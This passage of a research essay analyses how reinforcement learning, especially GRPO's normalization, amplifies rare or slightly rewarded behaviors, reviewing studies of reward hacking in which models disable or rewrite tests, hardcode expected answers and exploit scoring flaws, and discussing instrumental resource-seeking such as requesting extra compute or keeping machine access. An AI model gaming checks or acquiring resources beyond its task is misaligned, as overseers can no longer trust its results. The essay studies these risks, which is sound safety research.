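The division can erase large differences too. He and colleagues studied models that may decline to answer. The user sets an accuracy target, which determines the penalty for a wrong answer. A correct answer scores 1, declining scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −1 at a target of 50% and −9 at a target of 90%. In a group that contains only wrong answers and refusals, the division makes the advantages the same at both targets. Earlier researchers had trained a model this way and found that it ignored the user's target. He and colleagues removed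 the division and adjusted the scale of the penalties. Their 4-billion-parameter model then declined about 19% of questions at a target of 10% and about 49% at a target of 90%. Because they also changed the penalties, removing the division may not account for the whole improvement.

### The same gain as a bonus and as a higher pass rate

GRPO's apparent high sensitivity to small advantages in the second group of eight doesn't extend to the computing-time example. Extra time only makes a rollout slightly more likely to pass, and adds nothing to the reward of one that would have passed anyway.

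To compare the two kinds of gain, suppose that four of the eight rollouts in each group include some behavior, and that the policy passes 80% of its tasks without it. In the first case, the behavior raises the pass rate to 81%. In the second, the pass rate stays at 80%, but the scorer adds 0.01 to the score of every rollout that includes the behavior, pass or fail. The average push is the mean advantage of the four rollouts with the behavior minus that of the other four, averaged over many groups. The table also shows how many groups it takes for this push to reach two standard errors.

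| Source of the 0.01 gain | Average push, no division | Average push, with division | Groups needed, no division | Groups needed, with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate of 81% instead of 80% | 0.01 | 0.024 | 3,100 | 3,200 |
| Certain bonus of 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 3,200 | 33 |

In about 17% of groups, all eight rollouts pass, so the certain bonus is the only difference in reward, and the division turns it into a gap of 2 in advantage. If the behavior only raises the pass rate, the rewards in an all-pass group are identical, so every advantage is zero and the group doesn't change the model. In groups with mixed results, the division enlarges the effects of extra time and luck by the same factor. With or without the division, the four rollouts with the request have more passes than the other four in 33.1% of groups and fewer in 30.5%.

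Rewards used in practice can include small but certain terms. Wang and colleagues trained agents on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, with 10 points for finishing and a deduction of 0.1 for every action. If every rollout in a group solves the puzzle and half take one extra action, GRPO gives the shorter solutions +1 and the longer ones −1. In such a group, GRPO would strongly reinforce an instrumental means that reliably saved one action, even though that action changes the total score by only 0.1.

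The magnification can also discourage a useful action. Suppose the scorer deducts 0.005 for a request that raises the pass rate from 80% to 81%. The request still raises the average reward by 0.005, so an update without the division reinforces it. In groups where every attempt passes, the division turns the deduction into a gap of −2. The average push across all groups is then about −0.34, so GRPO would train the policy to stop making the request even though it increases the average reward.

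### Groups that produce no update

How often this happens depends on how many groups have uniform results. For rewards of 1 and 0, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derived an exact formula for the update from one prompt:

update = σ × (s₊ − s₋), where σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

G is the group size and k is the number of passes. The vectors s₊ and s₋ are the averages of ∇θ log πθ over the passing and failing rollouts, so s₊ − s₋ is the direction that favors passing. GRPO divides by the standard deviation σ, but σ also scales its update. It is 0.5 for an even split, 0.33 when seven of eight rollouts pass, and zero when all eight pass or all eight fail.

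Dr. GRPO, a variant that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025, omits the division, so its update contains σ² instead. A group with seven passes produces an update 44% as large as an evenly split group's, compared with 66% under GRPO. The division therefore shifts weight toward tasks the policy nearly always or nearly never solves. In very large groups, GRPO weights each point of improvement in proportion to 1/√(p(1−p)), where p is the pass rate. This weight is 2 at a pass rate of 50% and 4.6 at 95%, so one point gained from extra time would count for more on an easy task than on a medium one.

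In groups of ordinary size, much of this is offset because a group produces no update when all its attempts get the same result. Bay and Yearick applied their formulas to other researchers' records of how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved each of about 216,000 mathematics problems. With groups of eight, an average of 44% of the problems would produce no update. In a simulation of training, that share rose toward 100% as the policy mastered the problems.

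At a 99% pass rate, all eight rollouts pass in 92% of groups. Pass-or-fail rewards then rarely produce an update, so training rarely reinforces a behavior that raises the pass rate. But if the reward also includes a bonus that a behavior earns every time, even a tiny one, the groups in which all eight rollouts pass produce full-sized updates that depend only on the bonus. Small bonuses should therefore gain influence late in training, once the main task has become easy.

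DAPO, another GRPO variant, replaces groups in which every rollout passes or every rollout fails. This removes the groups in which a small bonus would dominate if the filter checks pass rates, but not if it checks only whether the rewards differ.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that discarding uniform groups biases the advantages in the groups that remain. At a true pass rate of 80%, the average pass rate in mixed groups of eight is 76%. That error is four times the gain from extra time, but it affects rollouts with and without the request equally, because the program subtracts the same group mean from both.

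### Full-sized steps made of noise

The division can't tell a real difference from an accidental one. If a scorer's ratings fluctuate slightly at random, GRPO enlarges the fluctuations just as it enlarges a true bonus. Wang and colleagues proved a version of this for rewards that combine a rollout's true value with independent noise. With K rollouts, the mean squared error of the normalized gradient is at least

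(1/K) × (τ² / RV) × E‖s‖²

where τ² is the variance of the noise, RV is the total variance of the reward on that prompt, and s is ∇θ log πθ for one rollout. They describe the error as growing in inverse proportion to RV. Noise is itself part of RV, however, so the ratio can't exceed 1. When the true differences shrink and the noise stays the same, the ratio approaches 1 and the update keeps its normal size, but almost all of it is accidental. If true values vary by 0.001 and the noise by 0.01, noise makes up 99% of the variance. Without the division, that prompt would produce only a very small step.

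For a scorer without random error, such as a fixed set of tests, τ² is zero and the theorem gives no information. In the computing-time example, the luck comes from variation in the policy's solutions. The comparison is still useful if we count everything except the request as noise. If half of the rollouts include the request, it explains less than 0.02% of the variance in reward.

Experiments fit this account reasonably well. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on ordinary chat prompts. They used a learned reward model, which gives most responses slightly different and somewhat noisy scores. Dropping the division raised the model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on one chat benchmark and from 61.1% to 68.1% on a creative-writing test. On mathematics problems with exact pass-or-fail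 rewards, dropping it made little difference.

Other results on checkable tasks vary. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), models learned to combine given numbers into a target number. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 85% average accuracy without the division and 60% with it, but a 3-billion-parameter model did about equally well either way. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports that in short runs of a 1-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, dropping the division changed accuracy about as much as changing the random seed did. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge and Liang (2026) prove that the division can speed up convergence by adapting the step size to each prompt, but they found no statistically significant difference between normalization schemes at 7 billion parameters.

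These experiments measured success at the main task, where large differences in reward dominate, so two runs with equal accuracy could still differ in whether they picked up a habit worth one point. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* gives more direct evidence that the division changes which behavior training settles on. Its experiment sampled answers in groups of four and included a bonus for diverse answers in the reward. Theory predicts that the policy will give the best answer 87.5% of the time without the division and 68.6% with it. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with the division ended at 69.5%. That bonus was large, and none of these studies tried one of 0.01.

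### What would make "slack" measurable

Carlsmith's notion of slack helps describe how much these small differences matter. Slack is the room that training leaves for behavior that earns less than the maximum. He expects it to vary between stages of training, and his impression is that pretraining has less of it than reinforcement learning. He also thinks developers could probably reduce it by training longer and on more data.

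He gives little argument for the difference between stages, but 2023 work by Razin and colleagues supports it. Supervised training, which uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, directly raises the probability of the given text, so its gradient doesn't vanish when the model's own responses all earn the same reward. In a simplified linear model, the time reinforcement learning takes to correct a mistake grows at least as fast as 1/S², where S is the initial standard deviation of the reward. For supervised training, the time grows no faster than the logarithm of 1/S. Pretraining also provides much more feedback, because every token has a known correct continuation, while a whole rollout in reinforcement learning usually gets a single score. But low slack in pretraining means close imitation of text, so pretraining would favor requests for computing time only to the extent that people make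 them in similar documents.

Carlsmith can't make the notion of slack much more precise and suspects that thinking in these terms may turn out to be misleading. He also separates slack from the variety of the training data, since even the strictest training can't favor one goal over another when both earn the same reward, as with the two gold-coin goals described earlier. He leans toward preferring less slack, because developers could then be more confident about what kind of model they will get, and because relying on slack to produce good goals strikes him as "wishful thinking".

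Slack can be partly quantified. By the earlier two-standard-error test, the smallest gain distinguishable from luck is about 2s/√n, where n is the number of rollouts that contain the behavior and s is the standard deviation of the reward. In a run of 840,000 rollouts with s = 0.4, this is about 0.3 percentage points for a behavior that occurs in one rollout in ten, and about 2.8 points for one that occurs in one rollout in 1,000. The run therefore has little slack for a common behavior worth one point, but a lot for a rare one worth the same. Longer runs reduce slack slowly, since halving the detectable gain takes four times as many rollouts. Even when a gain is large enough to detect, early luck can still decide the outcome if the learning rate is too high.

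In the table above, normalization (dividing by the group's spread) cut the number of groups needed to detect a guaranteed bonus from 3,200 to 33, but didn't reduce the number needed to detect an equal gain in pass rate. A single label for a whole training run, such as "high slack", doesn't capture this difference. It would be more useful to report the size of the gain, how often the behavior occurs, and whether the gain is a reliable bonus or a better chance of success.

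Many training programs also limit how far the policy can move from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. They subtract a penalty of λ times the KL divergence, which measures how much the policy's probabilities differ from the reference model's. Wang and colleagues found that the gradient from the reward grew with the spread of a prompt's rewards, while the combined gradient from this penalty and a similar term that encourages randomness stayed about the same. The penalty therefore has the most influence relative to the reward when a prompt's rewards are close together.

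Even in a run of unlimited length, the penalty keeps a rewarded behavior from completely replacing the alternatives. Without normalization, the policy that maximizes reward minus penalty multiplies the odds of a behavior that always earns a bonus Δ by e^(Δ/λ), where λ is the weight on the penalty. A behavior that starts at 10% and earns a bonus of 0.01 ends at 10.9% if λ is 0.1, at 23% if λ is 0.01, and at almost 100% if λ is 0.001.

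The rate of computing-time requests has a much lower ceiling. If passing depends only on what the policy writes, the best policy under a very weak penalty produces only passing responses, in the same relative proportions as before. Requests occur in 10.1% of passing responses, so their rate would rise from 10% to 10.1% and then stop, because extra time can't help a policy that always passes. No real policy can predict its own successes that well. But the calculation shows that training may make a small instrumental advantage less valuable, by improving the policy at the task itself, before it has strengthened the habit of using that advantage.

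## Why a behavior must be tried before it can be reinforced

The calculations so far are for a policy that already requests extra computing time in one attempt out of ten or one out of 1,000. No update can directly reinforce a behavior that never appears in a rollout, however useful it would be.

Suppose the policy would request extra time in only one rollout per million. A run of 840,000 rollouts then has a 57% chance of containing any requests, and if it does, there will usually be just one or two. If the only rollout with a request fails, which happens 19% of the time, the update makes requests even rarer. If it passes, the update strengthens everything in the rollout, though the extra time probably didn't cause the pass.

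Language models explore mainly by sampling each token at random according to the policy's probabilities. A behavior that never appears in a rollout can still become more common because it shares weights with behaviors that do appear, but the reward it would have received has no effect on that change.

### How a common action can beat a better one

Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects the result, published several toy models of this in 2026. In one, a bandit with three actions, the model can fail the task, attempt it honestly and succeed 80% of the time, or exploit a scoring flaw that always works. The average rewards are 0, 0.8 and 1. On average, an update changes each action's logit in proportion to the action's probability times its advantage.

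Suppose the policy starts with a 90% chance of the failing action, which earns 0, a 9% chance of the honest action, which earns 0.8, and a 1% chance of the exploit, which earns 1. The average reward is then 0.082. Each action's logit changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus that average. This product is 0.09 × 0.718, or 0.065, for the honest action and 0.01 × 0.918, or 0.009, for the exploit. The exploit's advantage is 1.28 times as large, so the honest action's logit rises faster as long as the honest action is more than 1.28 times as likely as the exploit, and here it is nine times as likely. If the exploit earned 0.81 instead of 1, the honest action would need to be only 1.014 times as likely.

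The honest action doesn't keep this lead forever. Once the policy chooses it almost every time, the average reward is close to 0.8, so the honest action has almost no advantage left, while the exploit still has an advantage of about 0.2. Without noise and with a learning rate of 0.1, the probability of the honest action passes 90% after roughly 200 steps. The probability of the exploit falls to about a third of 1%, and the exploit needs more than 10,000 steps to take over. If its reward were higher by only 0.01 instead of 0.2, the takeover would take more than 20 times as long.

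Sampling makes the outcome less predictable. In Geodesic's simulations with small groups of rollouts, policies with the same starting probabilities learned different behaviors, depending on what they sampled in the first few steps. Some starting probabilities that led to honest behavior in the noise-free model occasionally led to the exploit in the simulations.

If two actions are equally good, their initial probabilities determine which one training favors, as in the result by Barzdukas and colleagues described earlier. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which analyzes GRPO with unreliable scoring, calls the same pattern "The Winner Takes It All". Geodesic warns that its toy models don't prove that language models behave this way, partly because the toy models include only one task.

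Experiments on small language models show a similar competition. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models from scratch on mathematical text that included solutions in several recognizable formats, then rewarded correct answers to grade-school word problems. The models quickly settled on one format, usually the one most accurate at the start.

In one model with 150 million parameters, 62% of the initial answers used the format of the OpenMathInstruct1 dataset and 28% used the format of another dataset, TinyGSM. TinyGSM's format became dominant during the first pass through the problems. Zhao and colleagues then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining. The initial shares stayed about the same, and answers in TinyGSM's format were still more accurate, but OpenMathInstruct1's format became dominant and overall accuracy fell. Two models can therefore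 start with a similar mix of formats and end up favoring different ones, and a less accurate format can win out even when the more accurate one is already common.

### Reward hacking as a test

The best measurements of how training amplifies rare behavior come from studies of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward through a flaw in the scoring without doing the intended task. Reward hacking is an easier case than a small instrumental advantage because the payoff is usually large. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) gave 0.5 points for code that compiles and 3 more for code that passes the tests or exploits a flaw in them. On a problem the model can't solve, the exploit raises the reward from 0.5 to 3.5.

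Deng and colleagues did 325 training runs with two Qwen3 models, of 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. The runs covered two kinds of flaw and produced more than 19 million rollouts. For each run, they recorded the *onset* of hacking, the first step at which at least half of the rollouts were hacks.

Policies that hacked more before training didn't always reach a 50% hacking rate sooner, and some took much longer. Others that had hardly hacked at all got there quickly. In one environment, the exploit that eventually dominated was at first far rarer than ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass the weak check.

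Chance is part of the explanation. When the researchers used five runs of a recipe to predict the median onset in five more runs of the same recipe, the average error was 24%. They also built a simulator that tracks how likely correct, hacking and other answers are on each problem. After they fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model, it predicted the larger model's median onset with an average error of 11%.

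Exploitation tended to begin earlier when the model made more attempts at each problem. Deng and colleagues tried between 16 and 64 attempts in these comparisons. An exploit with a probability of 0.1% per attempt appears in about 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts and 6.2% of groups of 64, so larger groups are more likely to contain an exploit that the update can reinforce.

Learning rate also had a strong effect. At less than half the usual rate, the simulator and the real runs both predicted the onset with an error of exactly zero. Deng and colleagues recorded the last training step as the onset whenever a run did not reach 50%, so the zero error probably means that no run did.

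Changing only the order of the problems also changed when hacking began. It began earlier when training started with easy problems, possibly because the hard problems were then grouped at the end, where the model rarely found a correct solution that could compete with the exploit. The researchers used the simulator to choose four orderings meant to delay hacking. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orderings than with four ordinary ones, and accuracy before hacking began was slightly higher.

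The simulator also estimates how much hacking on one problem increases hacking on the others. The problems with the strongest influence weren't simply those where hacking was most common. So a model that never tries an exploit on one problem may still learn it from another. This matters for instrumental behavior because extra computing time could help with almost any coding task. A policy can try requesting it on many tasks, and what it learns on one could affect the rest.

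### What earlier training makes available

Fine-tuning can determine whether a model tries a behavior at all. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and it can change either. Training rewards the model when the test passes, and the researchers separately check whether it solved the original puzzle.

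They first trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. The other six got better at solving the puzzle.

The researchers next fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, before starting reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, which is a common way to filter such data. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating, although nobody had asked o4-mini to. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated, but within about 100 steps of reinforcement learning, several had learned to exploit the test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which hadn't cheated after reinforcement learning alone, now cheated in 96% of its answers when it always chose the most probable token.

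When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples and repeated the same reinforcement learning, this model's cheating rate stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. The comparison shows why a measured rate of "almost zero" is hard to interpret on its own. Behaviors with probabilities of one in 1,000 and one in a billion both look absent in a small sample, but only the rarer one is likely to stay absent through a training run.

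The examples also influenced which exploit the model learned. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always disabled the test, as some of o4-mini's solutions had. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned from reinforcement alone, changed the puzzle instead.

Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever cheated even after seeing the examples, and two smaller models cheated less than 20% of the time. A further experiment used 2,000 fine-tuning examples and varied the share that showed cheating. Llama 3.2 3B ended near 80% cheating whether that share was 5%, 10% or 20%, but it got there sooner with larger shares. Qwen2.5-3B ended at about 19% with the smallest share and around 50% with the larger ones. In that model, the share affected both how fast cheating spread and how common it was by the end of the run.

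The tendency also carried over to ordinary programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues tested the models on HumanEval, a standard set of coding tasks, and used another language model to identify cheating among answers that passed the visible tests. The cheating rate for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% afterward. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after reinforcement learning. The models cheated by writing programs that reproduced the expected answers to the visible tests, a different technique from the ones in the puzzle. Penalizing cheating during reinforcement learning reduced the later rate in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 38% to 15%, so the carryover depended at least partly on what training had rewarded.

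The same pathway could introduce requests for computing time. If a stronger model makes such requests in a small share of its successful solutions, a developer who filters only for success will pass them on to the next model. Reinforcement learning could then amplify the requests, though a gain of one point would amplify them much more weakly than a successful cheat.

### Whether a behavior can be too rare

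Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports that there is "no safe rarity threshold" for reward hacking. The company trained Llama 3.2 1B to write stories about an ancient forest, and secretly added a reward for using a particular word. Each run lasted 100 steps and used a different word:

| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half of the stories contained it |
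|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% by the last step and was still rising. When the initial rate was above about 1%, each halving of it lengthened the delay by only a few steps. Below that, the delay grew much faster because the model spent most of the time producing hardly any examples of the behavior.

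These results show that a rate of 0.16% is high enough for a behavior to be reinforced, but a lower rate might not be. All six percentages are multiples of one in 640, which suggests that Prime Intellect counted the words in 640 stories and found "Tuesday" in one of them. The true rate could easily have been several times higher or lower. If the batch size of 128 refers to stories, the word appeared about once every five steps at first. A word that appeared in one in a million stories would have had only about a 1% chance of appearing during the run.

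The model also learned to use the secret word faster when the main task contributed little to the update. In other experiments, the model had to follow writing rules, and the secret word was "silver". When the rules were so strict that the model almost never satisfied them all, half of the responses contained "silver" after 38 steps. Reaching that level took 47 or 51 steps when the model satisfied the rules from the start, and 58 or 77 when it could still gradually improve at following them.

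The wording of a prompt can change what a model tries. An instruction not to write about metals made the 1-billion-parameter model adopt "silver" after 41 steps instead of 64. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals, even to prohibit them, made "silver" more likely.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, found it much harder to produce reward hacking. For *Investigating reward hacking*, it built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of scoring flaws and included hints from which a model could work out each exploit. It trained Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters and tried many variations. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt explicitly told them to look for exploits.

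Lack of ability doesn't fully explain why a model fails to try an exploit. After fine-tuning on examples of some exploits, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the exploits on problems with unfamiliar flaws when told to look for them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS used exploits about 25% of the time, but Qwen3 did so less than 5% of the time. Exploration depends on how often a model uses an ability unprompted, which can be far less often than when it is asked.

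The model family doesn't fully explain the difference from Prime Intellect's result either, because Qwen3 models learned to hack in Deng and colleagues' runs. The variety of exploits may matter more. Prime Intellect rewarded the same word on every story, so each success directly strengthened the same behavior. EleutherAI's models faced 26 kinds of flaw, and success with one helped with the others only if the model generalized. Each exploit could therefore be available on only a small part of the training problems, and the models could rarely try it even there.

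In later work, EleutherAI tried to measure exploit rates too low to observe directly. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on examples of exploits and tested it at several points during fine-tuning. At the earliest point, they saw only two exploits in about 10,000 attempts. To estimate the rate with fewer attempts, they gave the model the opening words of a line of reasoning that led toward an exploit, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to start that way on its own. Early in training, these estimates were 100 to 100,000 times too low.

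Early exploits often seemed accidental. In one early test, 62.5% of the 56 exploits came after reasoning that contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass", compared with 16.7% of 192 exploits in a later test. The training was supervised fine-tuning, so these results don't show how reinforcement learning would amplify the accidents. But they suggest that a policy can try a useful means without reasoning about its usefulness. For example, an agent might leave a process running by mistake and so keep access to a machine that helps with a later step.

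### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

When a behavior spreads depends on more than its frequency and payoff. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) distinguish a flaw's *discoverability*, which is how early hacking begins, from its *exploitability*, which is how fast hacking spreads afterward. In their test environment, CHERRL, one language model judges a response's quality and another adds a bonus if the response has a particular feature, such as a favored word, a blessing, self-praise or a certain format.

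Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on two kinds of task, general instructions and medical questions, with one of the four features in each run. Hacking began in six of the eight combinations, between steps 68 and 478. It never began in the other two. They think these features were too rare in the model's normal responses for the model to discover them before training ended.

In the six runs where hacking began, it usually started earlier when the feature already tended to accompany good responses. The researchers compared the odds of the feature in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. Hacking began by about step 116 when the odds were about equal, but after step 450 when the feature was roughly half as likely in successful responses, as with self-praise. The proposed explanation is that training strengthens successful responses, so whatever usually accompanies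 success also becomes more common. However, six runs are too few to separate this pattern from the effects of other differences between the features.

Training can make a behavior more common even if the behavior isn't useful. Suppose that 20% of a coding agent's attempts are careful and the rest are hasty, and that the agent requests extra time in 40% of careful attempts and 2.5% of hasty ones. Overall, it requests time in 10% of attempts. If careful attempts pass more often, training might make nearly every attempt careful, and the request rate would rise to about 40% even if the extra time never changed a result. A rise that large would hide the effect of a one-point gain from the extra time. If hasty attempts contained most of the requests instead, training could make requests rarer even if they were slightly useful.

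How exploitable a feature was depended more on how easily the model could produce it. When told directly to use the favored words, Qwen3-4B always did, but it produced the required format in only 66% of responses. In the one run where the model learned to exploit the format feature, hacking spread much more slowly than in the other five.

Wang and colleagues also varied the size of the bonus, which comes closest to testing a small payoff. When they raised it from 0.3 to 1.0, the favored word reached 20% of responses to medical questions at step 80 instead of step 139. The required format on general instructions reached 20% at almost the same time, at step 169 instead of step 171. Their formal measure of onset showed a larger change for the format, from step 316 to step 262. But this measure requires a minimum gap between the scores with and without the bonus, and a larger bonus widens that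 gap even if the model behaves the same way.

The size of the bonus therefore mattered less than one might expect, and not at all in one case. GRPO's division by the spread of rewards could explain part of this, since it reduces the difference between a large guaranteed bonus and a moderate one. These results don't extend to the computing-time example, because even the smallest bonus was 30 times as large as the gain from extra time, and every response with the feature received the bonus.

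### A behavior that is both rare and only slightly useful

A small payoff is especially hard to reinforce when the behavior is also rare, because smaller gains take more appearances to distinguish from luck. By the earlier two-standard-error measure, a gain of 50 points takes about three appearances, and a gain of one point takes 6,400. To appear that often in a run of 840,000 rollouts, a behavior worth 50 points could start at a rate of roughly one in 300,000, while one worth a single point would have to start near one in 130. These figures are rough because they assume that the rate stays the same until the evidence has accumulated, and early luck can change it long before then.

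Prime Intellect's finding that rare exploits can spread, but slowly, applies best to behaviors that earn a guaranteed bonus, which GRPO can strongly reinforce from the first time they appear. It is therefore no reason for reassurance or alarm about a rare request for computing time. GRPO doesn't give the same strong reinforcement to a behavior that only makes success slightly more likely. If such a behavior starts out rare, it will probably remain rare throughout the run unless it spreads for some other reason.

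However, many instrumental behaviors may not be rare at the start of training. Exploiting a flaw in a test often requires an unusual idea, while asking for more time is ordinary behavior that people often write about. Listing a tool for requesting time in the agent's instructions makes the request even more likely. In the *Instrumental Choices* tests described earlier, even the eight less instrumental models behaved instrumentally in about 2% of runs, which is above one in 130. That rate may not apply to the start of training, because the tasks gave the models a specific opportunity to behave this way and the models were already trained. When the option is that easy to see, noise in the rewards is probably a bigger obstacle than exploration.

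A behavior that is rare on each task could also gain strength if it helps on many of them. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 post that mathematically models how patterns of reasoning spread, divides rollouts into those that use a certain pattern and those that don't. In the model, practice improves both kinds, and learning in one training environment partly transfers to others. The post applies this to reasoning about how to get reward, and notes that the analysis could equally apply to instrumental power-seeking. If the pattern improves performance on average and transfers at least as well as task-specific skills, training in more environments can make up for a lower initial probability. In the simulations, the number of environments required rose as a power of the pattern's initial rarity.

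This suggests how a general habit of acquiring resources could come to dominate even though each task rewards it only slightly. The author cautions against taking the details too seriously. The model also leaves out how training would find the pattern in the first place. Its equations describe a smooth average, so a pattern with a probability of one in a billion still receives a tiny update at every step, but a real run of 840,000 rollouts would almost certainly never produce it.

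## Learned heuristics and shards

Unlike in the simplified model used so far, a real network has no separate setting for how likely it is to request extra computing time. An update changes weights that affect many decisions, so a habit that forms on one kind of task may or may not appear on another. According to one influential account, reinforcement mainly builds collections of habits, each tied to situations like the ones that produced it. If that account is right, a trained system would take some familiar gains, large or small, and overlook unfamiliar ones.

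### Why reward need not become the goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that policy gradient training is unlikely to produce "reward optimizers", agents that reliably choose getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward. The trash-collecting robot would be a reward optimizer if it left the trash on the floor and pressed its trainer's button whenever the button was within reach.

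Each press of the button strengthens whatever led the robot to put the trash away. Early in training, the network does not reason about the button, so a press has no such reasoning to strengthen. Turner compares this with a robot that works in a blue room. Nobody expects the robot to put trash away for the sake of the blue walls, and the claim that it does so for the sake of reward needs just as much explanation.

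Later, the robot may learn that the button changes its behavior. This knowledge alone doesn't motivate it to press the button, because it still chooses based on the habits that earlier presses built, and those habits concern trash. It could even predict that pressing the button would train it to press the button again and collect less trash, which is a reason not to press it.

The original essay started from the claim that reward reinforces the computations that led to it, but Turner corrected this in November 2022 because it isn't true of policy gradients in general. A policy gradient changes whichever weights most affect the action's probability, which may not be the weights that produced the action. If an agent requests extra time out of habit, the update might also strengthen a broader tendency, such as thoroughness, that makes such requests more likely. The computations that preceded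 a reward therefore only roughly indicate what the network learns.

A common objection is that training selects for agents that earn a lot of reward, so it should eventually produce agents that aim at reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but few people make that their main aim.

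Kokotajlo (2025) states the objection more precisely in *AI Goals Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about future AI systems. Any motive other than reward will sometimes lead to a lower score than a motive aimed directly at reward, and each time this happens, training pushes the system toward seeking reward. Kokotajlo also notes that this argument is limited because training has a finite number of steps and the two motives may conflict only rarely.

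If a robot with a motive to collect trash earns 0.80 on average and a reward-directed robot would earn 0.81, the push toward reward is as weak as the push toward extra computing time in the earlier example. Noise could easily outweigh it, as could the fact that the robot learned the trash motive first. A reward difference too small to make a policy learn to exploit an instrumental advantage can therefore also be too small to replace its existing motives with a desire for reward.

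### What reward hacking shows about the goal

In December 2025, Turner responded to the objection that language models cheat on tests by distinguishing two behaviors that people call "reward hacking". In the first, a model finds an unintended way to pass a check, for example by writing the expected answers into its program. The second is what a reward optimizer would do, which is to try to raise the reward number for its own sake, for example by rewriting the program that computes it. Researchers usually observe the first kind, and a habit of making tests pass is enough to explain it, even if the model does not seek reward.

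A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. A model that writes about getting a high reward could be speaking loosely about doing well, repeating language from texts about AI, or describing reward as a means to something else. Telling these apart takes direct tests of reward-seeking, in which getting reward and doing the apparent task require different actions.

Turner gave up one part of the 2022 argument. Language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they can reason about it from the first rollout, and updates can strengthen that reasoning. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than in 2022, but still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay, thinks its main lesson is that trained systems don't seek reward by definition, but still expects various forms of reward-seeking.

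An agent that aims at working code and one that aims at reward both have a reason to request extra time if it raises the pass rate. For small instrumental advantages, the difference between these two goals therefore matters less than whether the agent predicts what its requests will achieve or makes them out of habit.

### How shards form and compete

Quintin Pope and Turner developed the idea of habits into *shard theory* in 2022, first as an account of human values. Their main example is an infant who tastes juice. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens whatever led to it, such as reaching for a visible pouch. At other times the infant gets juice by crawling across a room or crying near an adult, and rewards strengthen those responses too. Once the infant can remember objects that are out of sight, reinforcement can also teach it to turn around for a pouch behind it.

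A *shard* is the collection of computations that a series of similar rewards has built up. The juice shard becomes active in situations like those in which juice was the reward, and has little influence elsewhere. Several shards can be active at once, and Pope and Turner describe their competition as bidding. The juice shard makes plans that lead to juice more likely, while another might do the same for plans to stay close to a parent. The bidding is a metaphor, and a shard can be as simple as a reflex and need not be a small agent with aims of its own.

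The theory extends to AI systems by analogy, because reinforcement shapes them too. The logits used earlier can illustrate the competition between habits in a coding agent. Suppose the agent normally requests extra time in 10% of attempts, a logit gap of −2.2. Signs of a long calculation activate a habit that adds 4.4 to the gap, raising the probability of a request to 90%. If the prompt also mentions an urgent deadline, a habit of finishing quickly might subtract 3, lowering the probability to 31%. The sum doesn't include how much the extra time would help on the present task.

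### What the account predicts for extra computing time

A habit of requesting time can form only if requests come before reward noticeably more often than the alternative does, not just often. A uniform gain of one point barely meets that condition.

An average gain of one percentage point can meet this condition more easily if it is concentrated in a few recognizable situations. Suppose extra time raises the pass rate from 30% to 80% on one task in 50, a long simulation, and makes no difference on the others. The average gain is still one point. If the policy requests extra time in one rollout out of 1,000, a run of 840,000 rollouts contains 840 requests, far fewer than the 6,400 needed to distinguish a uniform one-point gain from luck. But about 17 of the 840 requests occur in long simulations, where three or four are enough to detect a 50-point gain. Training could therefore produce a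 strong habit of requesting extra time in long simulations without affecting how the agent handles other tasks.

The size of a gain in a new situation has no direct effect on such a habit. If a new task looks like a long simulation, the agent will probably ask for extra time even if it would finish early without the extra time. If a menu offers something that never appeared in training, such as priority in a shared queue, no habit responds to it, so the agent would overlook a gain of 50 points as easily as a gain of one point.

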